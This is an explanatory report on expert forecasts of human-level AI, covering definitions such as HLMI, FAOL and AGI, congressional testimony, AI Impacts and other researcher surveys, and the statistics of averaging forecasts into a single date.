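# Expert forecasts of human-level AI and the testimony given to legislators about them

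## What is being forecast, and what counts as testimony?

Forecasts of human-level AI, which people in the field call timelines, estimate when computer systems will match or outdo people across most kinds of work. AI researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders publish them, and some have given their estimates to legislators, mainly in the US Congress. Published timelines range from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they use similar words for different events.

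Two forecasts from 2026 appear to contradict each other. On September 30, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their whole research process, "not just the coding", by the end of 2028. He published the talk as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel, surveyed that April and May, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. AGI broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

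Kokotajlo's forecast is about automating one kind of work, AI research, inside an AI company. The panel's forecast covers all mainly non-manual occupations, such as auditing and contract law, and requires a product on the market. OpenAI could automate all its research in 2028, but the same systems might still be mediocre at auditing or too expensive to replace a human auditor.

So both figures could be right, but much disagreement remains. Anyone who accepted both would have to expect something like two decades between automated AI research and AI that does everyone else's desk work. But Kokotajlo told the senators that once companies automate their research, "everything will be happening faster and faster". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that differing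 definitions explain some of the disagreement across the field, but that people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, still come to very different dates.

### The events

The largest surveys of AI researchers use two definitions of human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that used both, conducted in the fall of 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. Under one, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

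Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to occupations. It arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. That is a gap of about 70 years, although the two should fall close together because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. One explanation they suggest is that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations and forget it when they read about tasks.

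The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a more detailed test for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The human standard is fixed at 2025 levels, so it does not rise if professionals get better at their jobs. A footnote to the institute's post instead sets the threshold at beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is stricter than the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would misjudge what the panel had forecast.

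Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "most" is vague enough for people to disagree about whether such systems already exist. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition. A New Year post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI that the researcher Ajeya Cotra edits, rejects his claim and calls for clearer milestones.

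Transformative AI is a different sort of target because it is defined by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues trace the definition to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modelers often take this to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster, or that AI automates a substantial share of cognitive labor.

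Kokotajlo's group works with narrower steps. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the automated coder as the point of "full automation of coding". AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives a working test: a company that had to give up either its software engineers or its AI coding tools would let the engineers go. The two are not quite equivalent, since a company might prefer to keep the AI even if its engineers still did useful work. Kokotajlo also told the senators that AIs already write almost all the code at the leading companies. That can fall short of either standard if people still decide what to build and catch the mistakes.

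AI research takes judgment about which experiments to run as well as coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore treats the automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence as separate milestones. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assumes in its model that the share of research and development work done by AI approaches 100% but never reaches it. The model therefore has no date for complete automation, which is why the title gives one for 99%.

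The AI Futures Project's model defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans "at virtually all cognitive tasks". Before the Senate, Kokotajlo described systems "better than the best humans at everything", and also faster and cheaper. Taken literally, "everything" includes physical work, which the model's definition leaves out.

| Event | Does physical work count? | Feasible or adopted? | Who judges? |
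|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, every task | Feasible | Nobody named; respondents apply the wording themselves |
| FAOL | Yes, every occupation | Feasible | Nobody named; respondents apply the wording themselves |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | No | On sale within the cost limit; wide use not required | A majority of the panelists |
| Transformative AI | Only through its effect on society | Adopted, since the change must have happened | Nobody named; growth statistics would settle some versions |
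| Automated coder | No | Feasible, inside an AI company | In principle the company, by what it would rather lose |
| Automated AI research (Kokotajlo's Senate figure) | Not in itself | Feasible, inside an AI company | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence | No in the AI Futures Project's model; yes if "everything" is literal | Feasible | Nobody named |

The definitions alone do not explain which forecasts are earlier. The LEAP panel's median date for AGI is 2050, later than the researchers' 2047 for HLMI, even though the panel answered more than two years afterwards and LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier target. It excludes physical work, allows the machine to cost more than the person, and permits failure on a tenth of the tasks. LEAP's commercial requirement could account for a little of the difference, but the different respondents and way of asking probably account for more.

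### Feasibility and adoption

Grace and colleagues attached the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to both of their definitions. For the individual tasks in the survey, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. They asked respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Truck driving could become fully automatable in this sense while people still drove nearly every truck, because regulators had not approved the system or hauliers had not replaced their fleets.

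Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival and effects of human-level AI into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then firms build it into products and ordinary work. Later, it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

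How long the stages take is disputed. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so the factory precedent is a weak guide to the delay.

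Even careful readers miss the distinction. The RAND review's summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording explicitly excludes. The review's chapter on definitions then gives HLMI an older and much lower threshold, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". According to the review, language models drafted most of its text, and its human authors checked and revised it. A congressional aide who relied on the review would know the correct forecast years but misunderstand which events were forecast.

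Such slips can matter for policy. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### What a median date leaves out

A proper timeline gives, for every year, the probability that an event will have happened by then. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. These probabilities are cumulative. The 50% for 2045 includes the 10% for 2030, so the chance that the event happens after 2030 but no later than 2045 is 40%. A curve of these probabilities over time can rise or stay level, but it cannot fall.

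The median date is the year by which the curve reaches 50%, here 2045. The forecaster is not predicting that the event will happen in that particular year. The curve rises by less than three percentage points a year on average between 2030 and 2045, and by less than one point a year from then to 2090, so the forecaster considers the event unlikely to happen in any single year.

The median also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. This forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event happens by 2030 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2090 or never. A second forecaster might answer 10% by 2043, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2047, which gives the same median with much less uncertainty. A third might answer 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2060. Her median is fifteen years later than the first forecaster's, but she thinks the event is twice as likely by 2030. A committee deciding whether a law has to be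 in force by 2030 should find her forecast more alarming than the first, although a list of medians would rank them the other way round.

Some medians are also conditional. Suppose the first forecaster, who gives a 90% chance that the event happens by 2090, is asked for a median date on the assumption that it does. The conditional median is the date when the forecaster's original curve reaches 45%, half of 90%. That is about 2043 if the curve rises evenly between the stated points. This date is only slightly earlier than the unconditional median because the forecaster is fairly sure that the event will happen by 2090. The gap would be larger if the forecaster were less sure. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

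Kokotajlo's "about 50% chance by end of 2028" is one point on such a curve. In his five-minute talk to the senators, he said success could come "any year now" but gave no figure for 2027 or for the years after 2028.

### Hearings and briefings

In Congress, forecasts like these mostly reach the public record through committee hearings. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the subject and invites most of the witnesses. The ranking member, who leads the committee's minority, usually picks at least one. Witnesses can refuse an invitation, but the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September 2026 hearing, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

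Witnesses often have a position to represent. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists four witnesses for one session that June: a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the chief executive of a security company and a policy analyst.

Each witness normally submits a written statement and then reads a shorter one aloud, usually for about five minutes. Kokotajlo's talk and his full written testimony are separate documents. Another witness at the same hearing, METR's president, published his full written statement online as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Written statements have room for definitions and qualifications, but press reports tend to quote what witnesses say aloud.

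Members then question the witnesses in turn. They can add documents to the record and, after the hearing, send further questions for written answer. This material is not always kept in one place. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the printed record of a hearing on the future of AI, contains the oral statements. The written statements are in an online repository, and a member's later questions to one witness "may be available upon request".

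Some committees put witnesses under oath, as the House subcommittee did in June 2026. A deliberate lie under oath is perjury, and a knowingly false statement to a committee can be a federal crime even if the witness is not under oath. Neither rule applies to an honest forecast that turns out wrong. No rule requires a witness who gives a date for AGI to define AGI or to give probabilities for other dates.

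Legislators also hear from experts in private, in classified sessions and informal briefings. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Mike Rounds, opened a public hearing by saying that members had just come from a closed session with experts from US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The public transcript lists the agencies but doesn't include what their experts said. If one of them gave a date, nobody outside the session can check which event it referred to or whether it turned out to be right.

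## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

AI researchers have polled one another about human-level machines since at least 1972, mostly in small groups at conferences, and the answers depended considerably on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 attendees voted on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on building AGI gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation, by 2040.

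The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected these earlier polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and ran a larger one. In 2012 and 2013 they emailed about 550 people in four groups, asking each for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. They used an older, looser definition of HLMI, as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human.

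| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Müller and Bostrom summarized their survey as giving even odds of human-level AI around 2040–2050. The overall figure was 2040, the same date given by the AGI conference attendees, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The other three groups all gave dates within two years of 2050.

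Respondents could also answer "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the 50% date, for which only seven people chose "never". But 28 people, about one in six, chose it for the 90% date, and including their answers would make the published date of 2075 later.

Some people refused to take part because they thought the subject was foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, to find out whether most of those who hadn't responded agreed with him. Three replied, too few to tell. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

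### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led all four AI Impacts surveys. She and her colleagues invited every author who had published in selected leading AI venues and whose email address they could find. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The later rounds added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, which raised the number of invitations to around 20,000.

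In 2022, 738 people took the AI Impacts survey, 17% of those contacted, and in 2023, 2,778 people did, or 15%. The figures for the latest round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analyzed 1,580 of them after excluding responses from people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

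In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace argues that large mailing lists normally get low response rates and that about 10% is typical for a list of 20,000. This is a fair defense of the 15% response rate, but it doesn't explain the later drop to 10%, because the 2023 and 2024 lists were about the same size.

The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50 each. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to open it. Any remaining bias of this kind would matter most for the questions about extinction. For timelines, the clearest known skew is geographic. In 2023, people who had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 16% less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents,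 so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The survey software gave each person a random selection of the questions, so Grace and colleagues had 1,714 forecasts of HLMI in 2023, 774 of FAOL and about 250 for each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Half the respondents gave all their forecasts as years and half gave them as probabilities. Because the software assigned the versions at random, the groups should have held similar views, and a large difference between their answers must come mainly from the questions.

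Almost all the questions stayed the same from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). That makes the rounds easier to compare than most polls on this subject. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Respondents answered in | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 | 104 |
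| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2022 date has two versions because the team later cleaned the data slightly differently and changed some code. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each date also depends on the team's judgments about how to fit curves to people's answers and how to average them.

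The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. It had moved another five years by the end of 2024. The switch from two venues to six does not account for the 13-year change, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Chance is also a poor explanation. Among people who gave their forecasts as years, a difference as large as the one between 2022 and 2023 would occur about once in ten thousand tries if opinion had not changed.

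Forecasts for narrower tasks barely changed over the same period, and far less than those for human-level AI. The team asked about 32 of these tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the 50% dates moved one year earlier on average. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. For most of the tasks that appeared in all three rounds, the dates were later than in 2016.

The FAOL date moved further than the HLMI date partly because the forecast chance of FAOL rises more slowly over time, so the same change in opinion shifts its date by more years. In the 2023 forecast, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. The chance of FAOL rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. If everyone became ten points more confident, the HLMI date would come forward by roughly five years and the FAOL date by roughly twenty.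 The 48-year drop in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 may therefore reflect a change of opinion no bigger than the one behind the 13-year drop for HLMI.

Individual forecasts in 2023 still ranged widely, so none of these dates is a consensus. The larger sample only made the average more precise. Researchers may not have realized how much they disagreed. Of those asked, 44% said their views on when HLMI would arrive did not differ much from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said they differed a lot.

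The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than humans in all professions. In both years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question and got 10% and 75%. These researchers therefore thought a rapid jump from human-level AI to superintelligence was possible but unlikely. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to follow much sooner than most of them did.

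### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two ways of asking for a forecast should give the same answer. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years will pass before the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate how likely HLMI is within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who says the chance will reach 50% in 2040 should also answer 50% when asked how likely HLMI is by 2040.

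In practice, the two framings produce very different answers. In 2023, the researchers who named years put even odds on HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put the date at 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the widely quoted date of 2047. Had they used only one framing, they would have published a forecast of 2040 or 2057, and readers could not have told how much the wording affected it.

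Fixed-years answers were also later in 2016 and 2022, so the difference was not a fluke of one sample. But the framing does not explain the researchers' move toward earlier dates, because even the half that gave later dates in 2023 forecast 34 years, compared with 37 years for both halves together in 2022.

The effect matters for comparisons with other polls. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and their median was 2040. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 survey is the answer from the fixed-probabilities half, which was also 2040, although the two polls combined their answers differently. Researchers in 2023 were therefore giving about the same date as the 2012–13 group, but for machines that beat people at every task and cost less, which is much harder than matching a typical human in most professions. Comparing the earlier 2040 with the published 2047 would wrongly suggest that the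 field had become more cautious.

The fixed-years questions about FAOL usually stopped at 50 years, which in 2023 meant 2073. The half of respondents who got these questions normally gave no estimates for later decades, so the combined date of 2116 depends partly on the shape of the curve the team fitted to their answers.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger than the gap between the two framings and harder to explain. It exceeded 60 years in every round before the latest one, when it was 56. Grace and colleagues list several possible causes, each of which a future survey could test.

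Respondents may not connect tasks with occupations. "Task" may suggest something small and well defined, such as transcribing a recording, while "occupation" suggests a whole career of judgment and responsibility. If this fully explains the conflict between their dates, respondents who saw both questions together would notice it and give closer dates.

The HLMI question also includes an assumption, absent from the FAOL question, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who fear a world war or a long ban on AI research should therefore set that fear aside for HLMI but can include it for FAOL. If this difference caused the gap, adding the assumption to the FAOL question would close most of it. The difference seems unlikely to account for seven decades, because a large share of respondents would have to expect a severe and lasting setback to science.

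The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go, and dated that too. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace judges until 2100 can't sensibly say that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. Respondents did not answer these questions before the HLMI question. If order is responsible, asking them first would push the HLMI date later. The FAOL date would then be the more carefully considered of the two, and quoting only the HLMI date would leave it out.

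The idea that only the word "occupation" brings physical work to mind has less support. If respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, they should have named manual trades as the last jobs to be automated. Their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Healthcare includes manual work such as surgery and nursing, but programming and mathematics are not manual jobs. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040, so the difficulty of manual trades probably doesn't explain why respondents put full automation as late as 2116.

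Some respondents may have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines. The definition ruled this out, but "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy. Researchers could check this by asking separately when the machines could exist and when they would be in use. If this explanation is right, the first date would be close to the HLMI forecast and the second close to the present FAOL forecast.

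Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This modestly supports the earlier date, but each respondent judged only one area, the typical respondent had worked in it for just five years, and machines will not match people at everything until the slowest area gets there.

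The gap has narrowed since 2022, but that is not evidence for any of these explanations over the others. Because the FAOL curve is much flatter, a general shift toward earlier dates would shrink the gap even if respondents still read both questions exactly as before.

### Other recent surveys

Several surveys of researchers are larger or more recent than those from AI Impacts. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) received answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers, and they believe their survey is the largest of its kind. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%. A large sample reduces random error, but the results could still be misleading if the 96% who did not reply differ from those who did.

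AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, also says that O'Donovan's team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, reported no effort to measure or reduce non-response bias, and apparently discarded 20% of completed surveys. The AI Impacts method is better on the first two points. The third criticism now looks weaker because AI Impacts later discarded 472 of its own 2,052 responses from December 2024, or 23%, though it had a clear reason.

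The larger survey doesn't seem to give a competing date. Tech Brew (2025) covered what was most likely the same survey and reported that 51% of researchers thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. The question did not cover timing, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree.

A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods instead. It had 475 participants, according to The Decoder, and accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with AI Impacts' date of 2042, from about the same time, because a researcher can doubt that today's methods will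 suffice and still expect someone to find better ones within 18 years.

The most recent poll gives much earlier dates. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer therefore falls between about 2029 and 2031.

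That is more than a decade earlier than 2042, but the poll is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds by that much. Its definition of AGI is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. A system could meet that definition without being able to wire a house or do every desk job, and without costing less than a human worker. Respondents picked a band of years and gave no probabilities. The 22.3% amounts to 23 people, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed, so its respondents were a much less selective group than researchers who had published at six named venues.

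Some of the answers also seem to conflict. About 66% of respondents thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, yet 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, a figure that Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports. So at least 18% of the sample must have held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have understood AGI differently in the two questions.

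### The missing company researchers

AI Impacts' sample has a gap that matters for forecasts like Kokotajlo's. AI Impacts invites people who published at the six venues during the previous year, so the December 2024 round went to people who published there in 2023. The companies that build the most advanced systems have been publishing less and less at those venues, and a researcher whose employer keeps her work secret will not be invited. The survey team believes that such researchers are probably under-represented, Portfolio reports.

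Including more AI company employees would probably make the combined date earlier if they share their chief executives' views. The heads of the leading AI companies expect much more progress than the LEAP panel's median expert does. But employees may not share those views, and those who do may have joined because they already expected AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern that expert surveys in general may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

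Company researchers would still be a minority among thousands of authors, so the average might not change much. The survey mainly loses their information. In December 2024 some of them had already used systems that nobody outside their companies had seen, and they knew how quickly AI was taking over parts of their own work. Academics had to guess at both when they were asked when a machine could replace an AI researcher.

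## How are thousands of answers turned into one date?

Each person who took the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability for human-level AI, rather than a single date. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which produced the published dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Other reasonable methods give quite different results. When Adamczewski reanalyzed the same answers in 2024, he got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073.

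### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. They started with 17,793 sets of answers, covering all the survey's milestones. They dropped 568 incomplete sets and another 555 in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible. If someone typed "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

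They then fitted a gamma curve to each remaining set. The gamma distribution is a standard description of waiting times. It starts at zero, so it gives no probability to the past, and two numbers determine it completely. If t is the number of years after the survey, the probability density at t is

f(t) = t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ sets its scale, and the constant Γ(k) makes the probabilities add up to 1. F(t), the chance that the event has happened by year t, is the area under f between 0 and t.

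To choose k and θ, the team looked for the values that brought the curve closest to the person's three answers. If those answers are the probabilities p1, p2 and p3 for the years t1, t2 and t3, the best curve is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p1 − F(t1))² + (p2 − F(t2))² + (p3 − F(t3))²

Statisticians call such a measure of misfit a loss function.

A gamma curve can match any two of the answers but usually not all three, because it has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ. Doubling θ doubles every date, so k alone sets both the ratio of the 50% date to the 10% date and the ratio of the 90% date to the 50% date. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers needs a k of about 4.5, and it reaches 90% after only 35 years. By year 100 it is above 99.99%, which almost eliminates the 10%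 chance this person gave to the event taking more than a century.

Adamczewski found misses like this in the real data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Measured by squared differences, that is a miss of ten percentage points, no worse than turning someone's 50% into 60%. Yet it multiplies the odds by 777. He argues for a different loss function, the log loss, which adds up the following quantity over the three answers:

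−[p × log F(t) + (1 − p) × log(1 − F(t))]

The log loss penalizes the miss at 90% about 25 times as heavily as the miss at 50%. He informally estimates that the squared-difference method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly.

Adamczewski also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. The mathematics behind these curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the results. Neither the new loss function nor the new curves changed the combined forecast much. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he does not fully understand the reason.

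The team could have avoided these problems by reporting the raw answers, but only for one question in one framing at a time, because combining the two framings requires turning the answers to both into complete curves. The fixed-years questions also refer to different calendar years in each round. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years, not the 50 used for FAOL, because the team kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

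### Averaging the probabilities

Once every respondent has a curve, the team reads off each person's probability for a given year and takes the arithmetic mean. With n respondents, the combined probability for year t is

P(t) = (F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t)) / n

Doing this for every year gives the combined curve, and the headline date is the year in which that curve reaches 50%. The team could instead use the median for each year, which is the middle value when everyone's probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest.

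Three invented forecasters, Anna, Ben and Carla, have curves that put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 10%, 30% and 80%. The mean is 40% and the median is 30%. The other rows of the table show what happens to the mean and median when one forecaster moves to an extreme.

| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | Anna | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 10% | 30% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
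| Carla becomes certain of HLMI by 2030 | 10% | 30% | 100% | 47% | 30% |
| Anna decides it will never happen | 0% | 30% | 80% | 37% | 30% |
| Anna becomes certain of HLMI by 2030 | 100% | 30% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Carla decides it will never happen | 10% | 30% | 0% | 13% | 10% |

When Carla raises her answer from 80% to 100%, the mean rises but the median doesn't change, because her answer was already above it. Similarly, when Anna lowers hers from 10% to 0%, only the mean falls. But when Anna moves from the lowest answer in the group to the highest, the median rises by 50 points and the mean by 30. The median is therefore steadier than the mean only when people's answers stay on the same side of it.

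In 2023, 1,714 people forecast HLMI, so one person could move the mean by at most 0.06 of a percentage point. One person usually can't move the median much either, because the answers closest to it are similar. The median becomes unstable when opinion splits into two groups with few people between them, and Adamczewski found such a split over FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the chance near zero and another put it near 100%. Hardly anyone gave an answer near the average of the two. Opinion on HLMI was lopsided in some years but never divided so sharply.

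Among people asked for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the median raw answer was 10% but the mean was about 25%, because a minority gave much higher figures. For dates centuries away, the mean is lower than the median. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a minority of very low ones pulls the mean down. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, the chance of FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843, because the mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves are still near zero.

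### Averaging years or odds

If the years themselves are averaged, one extreme answer can dominate the result. Suppose that Anna's curve reaches 50% after 60 years, Ben's after 40 and Carla's after 20. The average is 40 years. If Anna instead answers "a million years", the average rises to more than 333,000 years, even though Ben's and Carla's answers are the same. No equally extreme answer in the other direction can offset hers, because the earliest possible date is now.

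Even in a large sample, a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. About 875 people named years for HLMI in 2023, so a single answer of a million years would add more than 1,100 years to their average. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was 784,000 years and the median was 70. About 390 people named years for FAOL, so three answers of "never", recorded as 100 million years each, could account for almost all of that mean.

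Averaging probabilities instead of dates keeps a few very distant dates from dominating the result. Someone who expects HLMI in a million years and someone who expects it in 100 million both give it practically no chance by 2050, so both lower the mean by the same amount. This is why Grace and colleagues could choose an arbitrary number for "never" and find that their results did not depend on it.

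Taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski believed this was a theorem but had not written out a proof. It can be proved for an odd number of forecasters with steadily rising curves. The forecasters whose curves reach 50% by 2060 are the same people who give at least a 50% chance by 2060. If they make up more than half of the group, the median year is 2060 or earlier and the median probability for 2060 is at least 50%. If they don't, neither is true. The same argument applies to any other year and probability.

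The arithmetic mean of probabilities barely changes when a forecaster gives an event a tiny chance instead of a small one. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, so the mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, her estimate is ten times lower, but the mean only falls to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, or p / (1 − p). To combine n forecasts, one multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

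O = (O1 × O2 × … × On)^(1/n), and then P = O / (1 + O)

Probabilities of 1% and 10% correspond to odds of 1/99 and 1/9. The geometric mean of those odds is the square root of their product, 1/891, which is about 1/30, or a probability of 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 1.0%. The geometric mean is an improvement on the arithmetic mean if the extreme forecaster has good reasons for saying 0.1%, because the arithmetic mean discards most of the information in her forecast. But if she is overconfident, the geometric mean lets her pull the group's forecast too low.

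A single answer of 0% forces the combined forecast to 0%, even if a thousand other people said 90%, because the method multiplies the odds together and the odds for 0% are zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If the group includes both, the result is undefined. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey did answer 0% or 100%. For almost every year, many of the fitted curves also come so close to these values that a computer cannot distinguish them from 0% or 100%.

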